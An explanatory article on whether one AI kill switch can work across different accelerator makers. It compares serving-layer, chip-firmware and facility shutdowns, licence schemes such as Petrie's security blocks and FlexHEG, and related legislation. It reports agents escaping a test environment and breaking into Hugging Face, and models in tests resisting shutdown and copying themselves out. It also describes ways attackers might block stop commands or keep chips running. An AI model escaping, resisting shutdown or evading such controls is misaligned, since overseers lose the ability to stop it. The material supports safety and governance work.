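# Hardware-independent kill switches for AI systems: can one shutdown mechanism work across different accelerators?

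## What an AI kill switch is and what it has to stop

An AI kill switch is any mechanism designed to stop a running AI system quickly and deliberately. The name comes from factories, where, according to The Indian Express (2026), operators use such switches to halt a machine after an accident or a malfunction. A factory press usually has one motor and one supply line, but a large AI model has "no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026), because it runs as many copies at once, in many buildings, on chips from several manufacturers.

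A kill switch that works reliably on one manufacturer's chips could still leave copies of the same model running on another's. A hardware-independent switch would work the same way on any manufacturer's chips. Whether engineers can build one depends largely on which part of the system shuts the model down.

A model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists mainly of its model weights, the numbers that training produces. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs. At scale, it happens on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia and AMD GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Because the weights are files, halting the machines does not prevent the operator, or a thief with a copy, from running the model elsewhere with enough suitable hardware.

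### From the user's account to the power supply

Suppose an office worker sends a question to Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic. The route that question takes is unusually well documented because Anthropic described its systems in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), after three bugs degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025.

The question arrives under an account, with a password or digital key that proves the sender may use the service. The account can be with a company other than Anthropic. Amazon, for example, lets customers reach Claude through their existing accounts with its cloud business, AWS, under AWS's own access controls. Suspending the account or revoking the key shuts off one customer's access to the model without affecting other customers. An operator can also shut off less than a whole account. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the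 software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch for agents, programs in which a model takes many steps on its own. According to Axios, an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

Serving software then assigns the question to a machine. Anthropic groups its servers into pools, spreads traffic over them with a load balancer, and tends to send a user's follow-up questions to the server that took the first one. Turning a model off can mean either blocking new requests from users or ending the running copies. Only the second stops a model that is working without outside users, as when a developer tests agents internally. The draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, lists stopping inference, terminating user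 access, and suspending one account or pattern of use as distinct capabilities.

Each running copy of the model is called a replica. Claude is too large for a single chip, so Anthropic divides each replica across tens of chips or more. Ending a replica means ending its processes on all of them and clearing the weights from their memory. Ending one replica does little to the service, since the load balancer can send its traffic to the others. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI companies' infrastructure, records that Anthropic uses Kubernetes, a common program for running software across many machines. Kubernetes maintains the number of copies the operator has set, so it starts a new one when one dies. An operator who wants every replica gone therefore has to set that number to zero rather than kill them one at a time.

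The replica's chips sit in servers, ordinary computers with several accelerators attached. A data-centre server usually also contains a management controller, a small separate computer that can monitor, reset or power off the machine without its main operating system. A server is off when its processors have no power, whatever its software was doing. A single accelerator counts as off when it stops accepting work because of a reset, a lock in its firmware (the built-in software that starts and regulates it) or a missing permission. Throttling, which runs a chip at reduced speed, slows a system down but does not stop it.

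The last option is to cut the power to a rack, a hall or a building, or to cut its network connections, which blocks requests and answers even though the chips may keep computing. This is harder when a cluster spans several sites. *AWS' massive multi-state AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, a report by Semafor, described a cluster of Trainium chips called Project Rainier that, according to a person familiar with it, is spread across Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Data centres also have backup systems designed to keep workloads running through an outage. The developer may not own the building, either. CNA reported in *AMD to sell Anthropic tens of billions in AI servers* that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all the computing power of Colossus 1, a SpaceX facility in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. Anthropic can stop its own software there, but SpaceX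 owns the breakers.

### Why one model runs on several makers' chips

Claude is also the clearest current example of a model spread over different hardware. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) stated that it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs so that it can match each workload to the most suitable chip and give customers a more resilient service. Scarcity is probably as important a reason. CNA reported the company's recent hardware deals as a response to constraints on its computing capacity, and a developer short of capacity buys from whoever can deliver. In July 2026 AMD announced that Anthropic would deploy up to two gigawatts of its MI450 series GPUs from the first half of 2027. AMD added that Anthropic was already using an earlier AMD chip, but did not say whether that chip is used to run Claude for customers.

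Anthropic says it aims to give users answers of the same quality whichever platform serves them. A kill switch that works only on one maker's chips would therefore achieve little. If every Nvidia GPU running Claude stopped, the replicas on Trainium and TPUs would still be running, and Anthropic built them to be interchangeable with the ones that stopped.

The chips have less in common than their answers suggest. They differ first in their instruction sets, the elementary operations each can carry out. A compiler has to translate the model's program separately for each chip family, and the translation can go wrong on one family alone. In August 2025, Anthropic changed the code that selects Claude's next word, which exposed a hidden bug in the TPU compiler. A shortcut for finding the most probable words sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and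 certain numbers of requests processed together. The same test code gave correct results on ordinary processors. The bug was unrelated to shutdown, but a halt function written into the model's program would pass through the same compilers, so engineers would need to test it on every family before anyone could rely on it.

Firmware also differs, because each manufacturer writes its own and controls who may change it. The tools operators use to check a chip's condition or reset it differ as well. Nvidia's management tools do not work on AMD's GPUs, and AMD has its own software platform, ROCm. Google and Amazon mostly rent out their chips through their own clouds, where customers see the cloud's controls and little of the chip itself. Manufacturers also design their own roots of trust. A root of trust is the small protected part of a chip or server that checks signatures and that other security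 checks depend on. It makes attestation possible, which is when a machine proves cryptographically what hardware and software it is running. Because each manufacturer uses its own design and keys, an inspector who can verify one maker's proof cannot automatically verify another's.

### Above the chip, inside it or around it

There are three broad ways to deal with these differences. One is a serving-layer switch, which acts above the chip, in the software that admits users, issues credentials and assigns work. Making it hardware-independent takes almost no extra work, since a request blocked at this layer never reaches a chip of any make. However, the switch has to exist on every platform through which users can reach the model. At its worst hour, Anthropic's routing bug of August 2025 sent 16% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers, while the share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's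 Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed the fix on 4 September, and completed the rollout to its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September and to Bedrock by 18 September. This was a routine repair with careful checks, and an emergency stop would presumably go much faster. But the different error rates and dates suggest that what a user sees as one service is several installations, and that an order given in one place does not take effect everywhere at once.

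The larger weakness of the serving layer is that it exists only where the operator runs it. A thief who copies the weights can run them on serving software without the switch, and so can anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. An article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office reported him as saying that his bill, as written, would not affect open-weight models.

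A chip-level switch builds the stopping function into the accelerator's circuits or firmware, so it stays with the chip regardless of who owns it or which model it runs. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would need a valid authorisation to operate. HotHardware's article *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* described a related paper, produced with a research centre at the University of Cambridge, which suggested remote shutdown and an extra processor holding a licence that a regulator would renew. The choice between a stop command and an expiring licence greatly affects reliability, because the command must arrive for the system to halt, while the system halts automatically if the licence is not renewed.

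This route is hardware-independent only if every manufacturer agrees to build in the same function, so the think tank called for the countries with access to advanced chips to coordinate. HotHardware thought this feasible partly because so few companies make the hardware, and named Nvidia, AMD and Intel. That list is incomplete, because Google and Amazon also design accelerators, as the Claude example shows. Redesigning chips could also take years, according to The Indian Express. A redesign would not affect chips already in service unless their makers could add the function through a firmware update.

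A facility-level switch acts on the power or network that serves the chip. It is the most hardware-independent of the three because every accelerator needs electricity. It is also the crudest, since cutting a building's power stops every other customer's work there along with the model. Someone also has to know which buildings house the hardware running the model, which is hard to establish when the weights have been stolen. An operator can use several of these methods together.

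### Misuse, loss of control and government orders

How much hardware independence matters depends on why someone wants the system stopped. The everyday case is misuse, such as a customer using a model to write malware. The model is not working against the operator and the other users have done nothing wrong, so the best switch cuts off only that customer and can be reversed. Suspending the account is normally enough, and the make of the chip hardly matters.

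A system is harder to stop when its operator no longer controls it. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent that can do this may have obtained its own credentials, may be running on machines the operator does not know about, or may have tampered with the software containing the switch. This is the strongest reason for wanting a stop below the serving layer. A supporter of legislation quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, also pointed to controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers.

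Even a perfect kill switch also depends on someone noticing the problem in time. Under OpenAI's procedure since the July break-in, as Axios described it, an automated monitor alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Such monitors can miss attacks. Anthropic ran its own monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks, and it missed 20 of them in every run and caught only eight every time. Those attacks were designed to be difficult, so the figures are not a failure rate for ordinary use.

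Governments may also want a model stopped when its operator thinks nothing is wrong. Such an order is likely to cover the whole model, on every chip and through every cloud, and the authority will want evidence that it has really stopped. A serving-layer switch may be enough if the company is willing to comply. Chip-level and facility-level switches matter more if the company is unwilling or out of the government's reach. In June 2026 a US export-control directive led Anthropic to take two of its models offline, and Lieu complained afterwards that officials had no option between inaction and a complete shutdown. His bill therefore asks for throttling as well. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article from a trade body, describes a proposed amendment in Britain that would let the government order the shutdown of either an AI system or a data centre running one. Those two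 orders would require quite different switches.

### From research proposal to legislation

The idea was still at an early research stage in June 2016, when the World Economic Forum's *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) covered work involving Google's laboratory DeepMind. By 2024 the Washington licensing proposal had brought it into chip policy, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a bill that would have made AI companies provide kill switches. The June directive and the July break-in then brought the idea to Congress, where Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (U.S. Congress, H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. On 18 September Newsom reversed direction and told a new expert panel to consider a kill switch among other measures. Campaigners renewed their appeals for the federal bill after Democrats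 won both chambers in the November midterm elections, as Giella (2026) reported in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the outgoing Congress ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

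## Theory: what makes a shutdown reliable across many kinds of chip

Lieu's bill lists what a kill switch should be able to stop, but engineers also need to know what would make one reliable. The paper *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind the claim that someone can always switch a computer off: someone will recognise the danger in time, it will stay within components people can reach, and interrupting it will not create a greater hazard. According to the paper, these conditions can hold, particularly when a system has clear boundaries and its operators have tested their procedures.

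Recognising the danger is a separate problem from stopping the system. We can work out what a kill switch needs by tracing a shutdown order from the person who gives it to the last chip that halts.

### Seven requirements for a switch

The shutdown order has to reach every copy of the model. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, point out that someone must first find the hardware a rogue system is running on. They consider a shutdown relatively straightforward if all the copies are in data centres, but they think it is unclear whether one is technically feasible if the copies have spread to personal computers. Reaching every copy therefore requires a list of the machines and a switch that works on each of them. Nobody has that list for stolen weights or an open-weight model. An operator normally has it for its own service, so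 in that case the make of the chip affects only the switch.

The shutdown has to take effect within a known maximum time, not just a short average time, because the last replica to halt may be the one doing the damage. How short the maximum should be depends partly on how long people take to decide. If staff have 30 minutes to identify a false alarm, as at OpenAI, cutting a switch's delay from one minute to one second would gain little, but a delay of a day would cancel the benefit of deciding quickly.

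Each machine also needs to tell genuine orders from forged ones, or anyone could switch off a competitor's service. This is usually done with a digital signature. The issuer signs the order with a private key, and the machine checks it with a public key, which can verify signatures but cannot create them. A valid signature does not prove that an order is new, since someone could record a message and send it again months later. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) addresses this problem in a scheme of signed permissions for AI chips. Each permission contains the identity of one chip and a serial number, and the chip accepts only a number higher than any it has used before.

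Designers must decide in advance whether a machine keeps running or stops when it receives no signal, because networks fail and people sometimes cut them on purpose. Much of the disagreement over kill switches is about this choice.

Whoever gives the order then needs proof that it worked. A running machine that someone has unplugged from the network sends no reports, just like a halted one, so the evidence has to come from something that is still on, such as the server's management controller or a power meter. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest an indirect proof. They propose FlexHEG, a security processor that would share a tamper-proof enclosure with each AI chip and could keep the chip from working without a current permission. If the issuer could show that it had granted a chip no permission, outsiders would know the chip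 was off without inspecting it. They add that proving an issuer has withheld a permission is technically harder than proving it has granted one.

A stopped system must also stay stopped until someone decides otherwise, and then restart safely. Software that automatically replaces dead replicas, such as Kubernetes, can undo a shutdown, and so can a server that resumes its old job when the power returns. A later design, described in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), sets a chip's allowance of work to zero whenever it powers on, so turning it off and on again does not bring it back into use. A shutdown may also disrupt other people's work that depends on the model. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, calls for documentation of how to shut down individual functions as well as the whole application, and for measures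 to protect the business processes that rely on them.

Finally, an operator needs at least one switch that works without the model's cooperation, because some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) evaluates switches made of text, which a defender puts into web pages or tool outputs to halt any agent that reads them. These switches are about as hardware-independent as a switch can be, since text reaches the model in the same way on any make of chip. However, they work only if the text induces corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction from outside.

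### Stop commands and expiring licences

A stop command reaches a machine through cables, network equipment and software. Whoever controls these can keep the machine running by disconnecting the network cable, filtering out the command or moving the machine to a shielded room. Signing the command does not prevent this, because the attacker only needs to block the genuine command and does not have to forge one. Resending it does not help either, and the issuer cannot tell remotely whether the machine has halted or is still running.

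An expiring licence makes a chip stop, rather than keep running, when no renewal arrives, so the issuer can shut it down by doing nothing. Petrie calls his version a deadman's switch, which is also the name for the handle a train driver must keep pressed for the train to move. He argues that chips need one because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a shielded, offline chip in an unknown location. With an expiring licence, blocking the connection doesn't help an attacker keep the chip running, because it also blocks the renewal.

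Petrie and colleagues make the stronger claim in a FlexHEG footnote, calling the refusal to renew a time-limited licence "the only reliable way to implement any kind of remote 'off switch'", because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the device. Their argument is logical rather than experimental. It is persuasive if whoever controls the connections wants the chip to keep running. That could be the owner, a thief, or an AI system that has taken over the owner's network.

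The argument also assumes that the chip cannot run without a licence. Petrie's 2024 design, which manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update, leaves chips open to physical attacks, though he thinks these might need expensive equipment and be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The issuer also has to refuse a licence at the right moment, but an issuer that does not know what a chip is doing will presumably keep renewing its licence.

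The claim is also limited to remote shutdown, because a technician at the breaker does not need a message to get through. If the operator is willing and its network works, a command will probably stop the replicas much faster than waiting for their licences to run out. There is little reason to choose only one method, since an issuer could send a stop command for speed and refuse to renew the licence of any machine that kept running.

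The licence can also be outside the chip. Login credentials that expire after an hour apply the same principle in the serving layer. A facility could in principle install power controllers that cut the power unless someone renews a permission. Both would work with any accelerator. Chip designers still want the licence inside the chip because a stolen chip would no longer be subject to the credentials or the power controllers.

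### What an unreachable issuer costs lawful users

A chip that receives no renewal cannot detect whether the issuer refused it or the connection failed, so a licence also stops lawful work when the issuer is unreachable. Some of the difficulties already appear in a commercial product, Nvidia's software that lets virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical server) use its GPUs under licence. A machine that fails to obtain a licence starts at full capability and slows down after 20 minutes. After 24 hours, according to Nvidia, the machine can no longer run CUDA, the company's software for general computing on its GPUs. According to the technical blog terenceluk (2021), a licence lasts 1,440 minutes, or one day, by default, and administrators can set it anywhere from ten minutes to a week.

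That scheme exists to secure payment, but its faults would matter just as much in a kill switch. Ordinary faults can disrupt licensing even for customers who have paid. Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* advises customers whose machines cannot get a licence to check the connection to the licence server and the machine's date and time. According to Nvidia's *Licensing Issues*, a machine whose clock doesn't match the server's may appear unlicensed or go into a grace period.

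Suppose, for example, that a licence lasts 24 hours from issue and each chip renews it every 12 hours, with renewals spread evenly through the day. If the issuer starts refusing all renewals, a chip that has just renewed will run for another 24 hours, and one that was about to renew will run for another 12. On average, chips will run for another 18 hours.

An accidental outage at the issuer has the same effect. No lawful chips stop during the first 12 hours, provided they keep trying to renew. After that they begin to stop, and half have stopped after 18 hours and all after 24.

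More generally, if a licence lasts L hours and chips renew it every R hours, a refused chip keeps running for between L − R and L hours. An outage at the issuer begins to stop lawful chips after L − R hours, so the longest safe outage equals the shortest time a refused chip may keep running. Renewing more often narrows the range, but tolerating longer outages still means letting refused chips run longer. If chips renewed the 24-hour licence every hour, they would get through a 23-hour outage, but every refused chip would run for at least 23 hours. Guaranteeing a stop within one hour requires a licence of at most an hour, and an outage of less than an hour would then interrupt lawful work.

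Shorter licences also mean more renewals, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). A site with 220,000 processors, roughly the size of Colossus 1, would need 440,000 renewals a day if each licence were renewed every 12 hours, or about five a second. One-hour licences renewed every half hour would require about 120 a second. An ordinary online service could probably handle either load, but keeping the issuer reachable from every data centre at all times is likely to be harder.

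Petrie recommends making licences last long enough, for instance days, to restore communication by another route, such as satellite links or storage devices carried by hand. Longer licences also make a shutdown slower. Under a three-day licence with daily renewal, lawful chips would keep running through a two-day outage, but chips refused renewal would run for another two to three days.

A chip can also lose its safety margin when it restarts, because in both of Petrie's designs a power loss erases whatever remained of its current allowance. If a power cut also took down a data centre's link to the issuer, lawful chips could not resume work when power returned unless they had spare licences stored. But spare licences delay a deliberate shutdown. If each licence's term begins only when the chip first uses it, a chip that is refused new licences but holds three unused 24-hour ones can run for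 three extra days. Petrie suggests that issuers grant new licences only after attestation that the chip has used its old ones. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a built-in clock that makes unused licences expire.

Petrie and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the effect on lawful users. A chip whose licence had lapsed could fall back on a "baseline ruleset", a short list of permitted activities that might include work on a small cluster or inference with particular models that the authorities had approved as safe. This would limit the issuer's power over owners and reduce the damage from an outage, but it would also weaken the kill switch. If Claude were on the approved list, refusing a licence would not stop chips from running it. Petrie and colleagues warn that irrevocable approval is risky because a model's dangers may become clear only long after its release.

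### Hours, clock cycles and operations

The licence discussed so far lasts for a number of hours. Some proposals instead limit the number of operations, the individual calculations that make up a model's work, but that measure is not hardware-independent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, describes giving each chip a finite budget of operations, after which the user must apply for more.

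A licence for 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations lasts 86,400 seconds, or 24 hours, on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. It lasts 48 hours on another maker's chip that works at half the speed. If the issuer refuses to renew either chip's licence, the slower chip can run for a day longer.

The issuer could correct for speed by giving the slower chip half the allowance, but could not so easily correct for how busy each chip is. At a tenth of its capacity, the faster chip would take ten days to use up its allowance, and an idle chip would keep its permission indefinitely. Chips may also do the same job with different kinds of arithmetic. O'Gara and colleagues list floating-point arithmetic, integer arithmetic, memory transfers and energy as separate things that could be counted against a licence, and a chip performs the two kinds of arithmetic in separate units. Two makers' chips running the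 same model might therefore use up an allowance at different rates even if they produced answers equally fast.

Operations are a sensible measure for a regulator who wants to limit the total computation in a training run, however long it takes, but a kill switch has to work by a deadline.

Petrie counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's circuits, partly because they are the closest proxy for time and every AI chip can count them. His example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use that up in just under six days, and one running at one billion would take eleven and a half. How long the licence lasts still depends on the chip, but much less on its workload, since the clock keeps ticking between requests. Power-saving features that slow the clock would make the licence last somewhat longer.

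Elapsed time is the only one of these measures that gives the same deadline on every chip, and it requires a clock that the owner cannot alter. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists access to a reliable real-time clock as a desirable feature of the FlexHEG processor. O'Gara and colleagues note that attackers might try to slow such a clock by changing the conditions around it or interfering with its power supply. The clock would also have to keep time while the chip was off, so it would probably need a battery inside the protected enclosure. Either every manufacturer would have to build in such a clock, or an issuer would have to trust a separate device in each server or building.

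### When a switch covers only some of the chips

Even a perfect licence affects only the chips that need one. Suppose 60% of a model's replicas run on one chip family, 25% on a second and 15% on a third. A switch that works only on the first family leaves 40% of the replicas running. Extending it to the second family still leaves 15% running.

The value of a partial stop depends on the danger. If someone is using the model to send fraudulent messages in bulk, removing 60% of the capacity may reduce the harm considerably. But a single agent breaking into a computer network needs only one replica of the model, and the load balancer may send its next request to another chip family.

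The number of surviving replicas might even rise. Operators often set their software to add replicas when demand exceeds capacity, and suddenly losing 60% of them would have the same effect as a surge in demand. If spare chips were available, the software could start new replicas on the two families without a switch. An operator would need to turn off automatic scaling on every platform before stopping the first replica.

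### Separate switches or one shared mechanism

One answer to the coverage problem is to give each chip family its own switch. Suppose there are three families, each switch works 99% of the time, and their failures are independent. All three switches then work in about 97% of attempts (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99). In roughly one attempt in 34, at least one family keeps running.

The alternative is a single mechanism for all three families. If it also works 99% of the time, the chance of a complete stop is 99%, which is higher than with separate switches. But when it fails, all three families keep running. An operator could also combine the shared mechanism with the separate switches, so that a family keeps running only if both the shared mechanism and its own switch fail. The following figures assume that all failures are independent.

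| Arrangement | Every family stops | No family stops | Average share of replicas left running |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate switch for each family | 97.03% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| One shared mechanism | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Both together | 99.97% | 0.000001% | 0.01% |

Separate switches and a shared mechanism leave the same share of replicas running on average. Separate switches fail more often, but usually only partially, while the shared mechanism fails completely whenever it fails. The shared mechanism is therefore safer if a single surviving replica is enough to cause a disaster, and separate switches are safer if the harm becomes severe only when most of the service survives.

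Real switches are unlikely to be fully independent, though. Three separate switches might all wait for a command from the same office over the same network, and using different chips would not prevent a failure in either. If that office failed to send the command one time in 200, the chance that no chip family would stop would be about 0.5%, roughly 5,000 times the figure in the table.

Deliberate attacks change the comparison further, because the 99% describes accidents, whereas an attacker looks for a flaw and then uses it every time. A flaw in a shared mechanism would let an attacker keep replicas running on every chip that had it. O'Gara and colleagues therefore favour variety in chip designs, so that someone who defeats one design can attack only a fraction of all chips. This is sound if the aim is to limit the damage, but variety helps an attacker who needs only one replica, who then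 has to defeat only the weakest of the three switches.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) similarly criticizes shutting down whole chips as an all-or-nothing measure with collateral damage and a single point of failure. It proposes throttling parts of the chip instead, and describes full shutdown as suited to threats that are certain and severe. Throttling could spare more lawful work, but if every manufacturer used the same throttling circuit, a flaw in it would still affect every chip.

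Variety helps more when each chip has several different checks. Petrie would put many security circuits of more than one design into every chip, each controlling something the chip needs to work, so that no single vulnerability would unlock the whole chip. An attacker would then have to defeat most of the circuits, whereas with one switch per chip family, defeating one family's switch is enough. Combining a shared serving-layer switch with separate chip-level or facility-level switches helps for the same reason, which is why the last row of the table looks much better than the others.

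The extra protection increases the risk of stopping lawful work by mistake. If each of two independent mechanisms wrongly halts a service on 1% of days, a service with both will stop on about 2% of days. Petrie acknowledges that flaws in his security circuits could block legitimate use of a chip, though he expects normal chip testing to reduce the risk.

Manufacturers could also share only part of a mechanism, such as the licence format. Petrie describes the licence as a small signed file and does not tie it to any one maker's chip. He intends the same format to work with firmware at first and with more secure hardware later. If manufacturers agreed on such a format and each wrote its own code to check licences, an issuer could send the same kind of licence to every chip, and one company's programming error would affect only its own chips. A flaw in the format, or the theft of a signing key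 that all of them trusted, would still affect every chip.

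## Design studies: switches built into the chip

Whatever format a licence takes, something in or beside each chip has to check it and stop the chip from working without it. Engineers have proposed putting that check in small circuits spread through the accelerator, in its firmware, in a separate processor next to it, or in the counters that already measure its activity. These proposals require very different amounts of work from each chipmaker. In general, a check built deeper into a chip is harder to defeat but also harder to transfer to another make.

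### The 2024 proposals from CNAS and RAND

Early proposals for chip licensing were mainly meant to counter smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but a seller has little control over a chip once it has left the country. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes to address this with a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically. It would block the chip if either check failed.

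CNAS argued that much of the technology was already in commercial use. An iPhone, for example, uses similar features to block unauthorised apps, and chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia had many of the necessary parts. But manufacturers don't usually design these features to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make them secure enough.

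RAND, an American research organisation, published a related scheme called Offline Licensing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that a chip in this scheme would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. Because the chip would be throttled rather than shut down, a site with 220,000 processors would still have the capacity of about 2,200, and every replica on it could keep working at a hundredth of its normal speed. Throttling would make smuggled chips nearly worthless, but it would not stop an agent that did not need to work quickly.

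### Petrie's security blocks

Petrie's 2025 design would stop the chip altogether. In place of one security module, Petrie proposes thousands of independent circuits, or security blocks, each in control of some logic that the chip cannot do without. A block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to whoever issues licences, probably through the chip's owner.
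3. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has built permanently into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance by a set amount.
5. The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation it lets through. At zero, it blocks the logic it controls until a new licence arrives.

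The random number prevents anyone from using a licence twice. Petrie assumes that issuers might grant about 36 trillion licences over five years, and even then the chance that a new number would match an old one is about one in 10²⁵.

The logic that a block controls can be simple. One of Petrie's examples is a switch that sends data left if the first digit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. If enough of these switches stop working, the chip's results are useless. Tampering with a block could damage the logic beside it. The blocks contain only the public key, so there is no secret to steal from the chip.

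The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, at roughly four transistors each, and the random-number generator adds fewer than 100 gates. Petrie therefore estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

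Ansari thinks this budget is tight. Smartcards and payment terminals face similar attacks, and their protections against eavesdropping and induced errors need space and power that Petrie's estimate largely leaves out. Even so, the total would probably stay small. If each block were five times as large as estimated, 10,000 of them would use 2.5% of the H100's transistors.

The number of licences could be a bigger problem. With one licence per chip, renewed every 12 hours, a site with 220,000 chips needs about five renewals a second. If each chip had 10,000 blocks and each block needed its own licence, the same site would need about 51,000 a second. The issuer could put signing machines inside the data centre, but each machine would then hold a key that someone might steal. Using 1,000 blocks per chip would cut the load to about 5,100 renewals a second, but would leave an attacker with fewer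 blocks to defeat.

Because the blocks count operations instead of clock cycles, those in busy parts of the chip would use up their allowances first. The chip might then return wrong answers for a while before it stopped. Designers could halt the whole chip as soon as any block ran out, or give busier blocks larger allowances, which they would have to work out separately for each chip design.

Building the public key into the chip prevents anyone from reprogramming the chip to accept another issuer's licences, but it also means the key can't be replaced if a thief obtains the matching private key. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to cooperate in signing and using different keys for different batches of chips. He also warns that chips would be permanently disabled if an attacker destroyed every copy of the private keys. Manufacturers adopting a hardware-independent switch would have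 to agree on who held the keys before finalising their designs.

Petrie acknowledges other limits. The design needs substantial work from the leading accelerator companies, and the blocks, though small, could complicate a chip's layout. Outsiders would have to investigate the design, the factory and the handling of the keys before trusting the switch. Operators of isolated data centres may object to letting any data out of their chips, since the same channel could carry secrets. Petrie puts the data at about 10 kilobytes per chip, enough for the random numbers of roughly 600 blocks, but ten thousand blocks would send 160 kilobytes.

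AMD, Google or Amazon could probably use the same block as Nvidia, because it consists of standard circuit components and chip designers routinely buy ready-made circuits. But each company would have to choose which parts of its chip's logic the blocks controlled and place the blocks where they didn't slow the chip down. Auditors would then need to check every layout for computations that the blocks didn't control.

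### Licences in firmware

Unlike a new circuit, a firmware update might work on chips that customers already own. Petrie's 2024 design depends on three security features that he calls relatively common. The chip must verify that its manufacturer signed the firmware, block a return to older firmware that lacks the licence check, and have protected memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. Public documentation suggests that Nvidia's H100 has all three.

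Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, that a more robust version would take six months, and that deployment was possible within a year. He compared the task with the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021. He thought licensing was probably simpler because the chip would not have to detect what kind of work it was doing.

However, limited protected memory could make this switch slow. The chip has to record each licence it uses so that nobody can use it again, and Petrie guesses that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits for these records. If a chip had room to record 100 licences over a five-year life, each would have to last about 18 days, and the chip could run for up to that long after the issuer began refusing renewals. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to include fresh random data in each request, as the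 security blocks do, so that it needs no record of old licences, but this makes the system more complex.

Each chipmaker would have to write its own version and confirm that its chips had the necessary features. The companies could share the licence format, the issuer's software and the procedure for approving users. The issuer's public key would be in the firmware, so a manufacturer could change the key through an update, which is not possible with Petrie's security blocks.

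But a chip with these protections accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, so any manufacturer could keep its chips out of the scheme. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that several companies make the programmable components attached to an accelerator, and that one of them might be able to add the check without the main chip designer's help. That company could in principle supply components for more than one make of accelerator.

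Owners would also have to install the update. Petrie suggests compelling them by law, making the update a condition of favourable treatment in future chip exports, or linking it to the warranty. Attestation could show which chips had the new firmware but could not install it on the others. If a manufacturer signed even one release with a serious flaw, attackers could keep exploiting it on any chip that had not moved to a later version.

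### A separate processor beside the accelerator

FlexHEG would move most of the checking outside the accelerator. The original proposal, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), required that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check" without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The later FlexHEG papers relaxed this vision. Petrie and colleagues remain confident that some version is feasible, but accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

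FlexHEG's security processor, which the papers call the guarantee processor, is a small general-purpose computer that sits between the AI chip and everything else. The processor and the chip share an enclosure with sensors that detect break-in attempts. An attempt triggers the deletion of the chip's secret keys and, optionally, the permanent disabling of the chip. The designers keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The tamper response protects the kill switch but is not a kill switch, because it destroys hardware that a lapsed licence would only pause.

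*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists compatibility with several types of accelerator, ideally at short notice, among FlexHEG's goals. The most portable version puts the guarantee processor directly on the path that data and instructions take to the accelerator, an arrangement the paper calls an interlock. The processor can then treat the accelerator as a black box, so the accelerator's designer has less need to share how it works internally.

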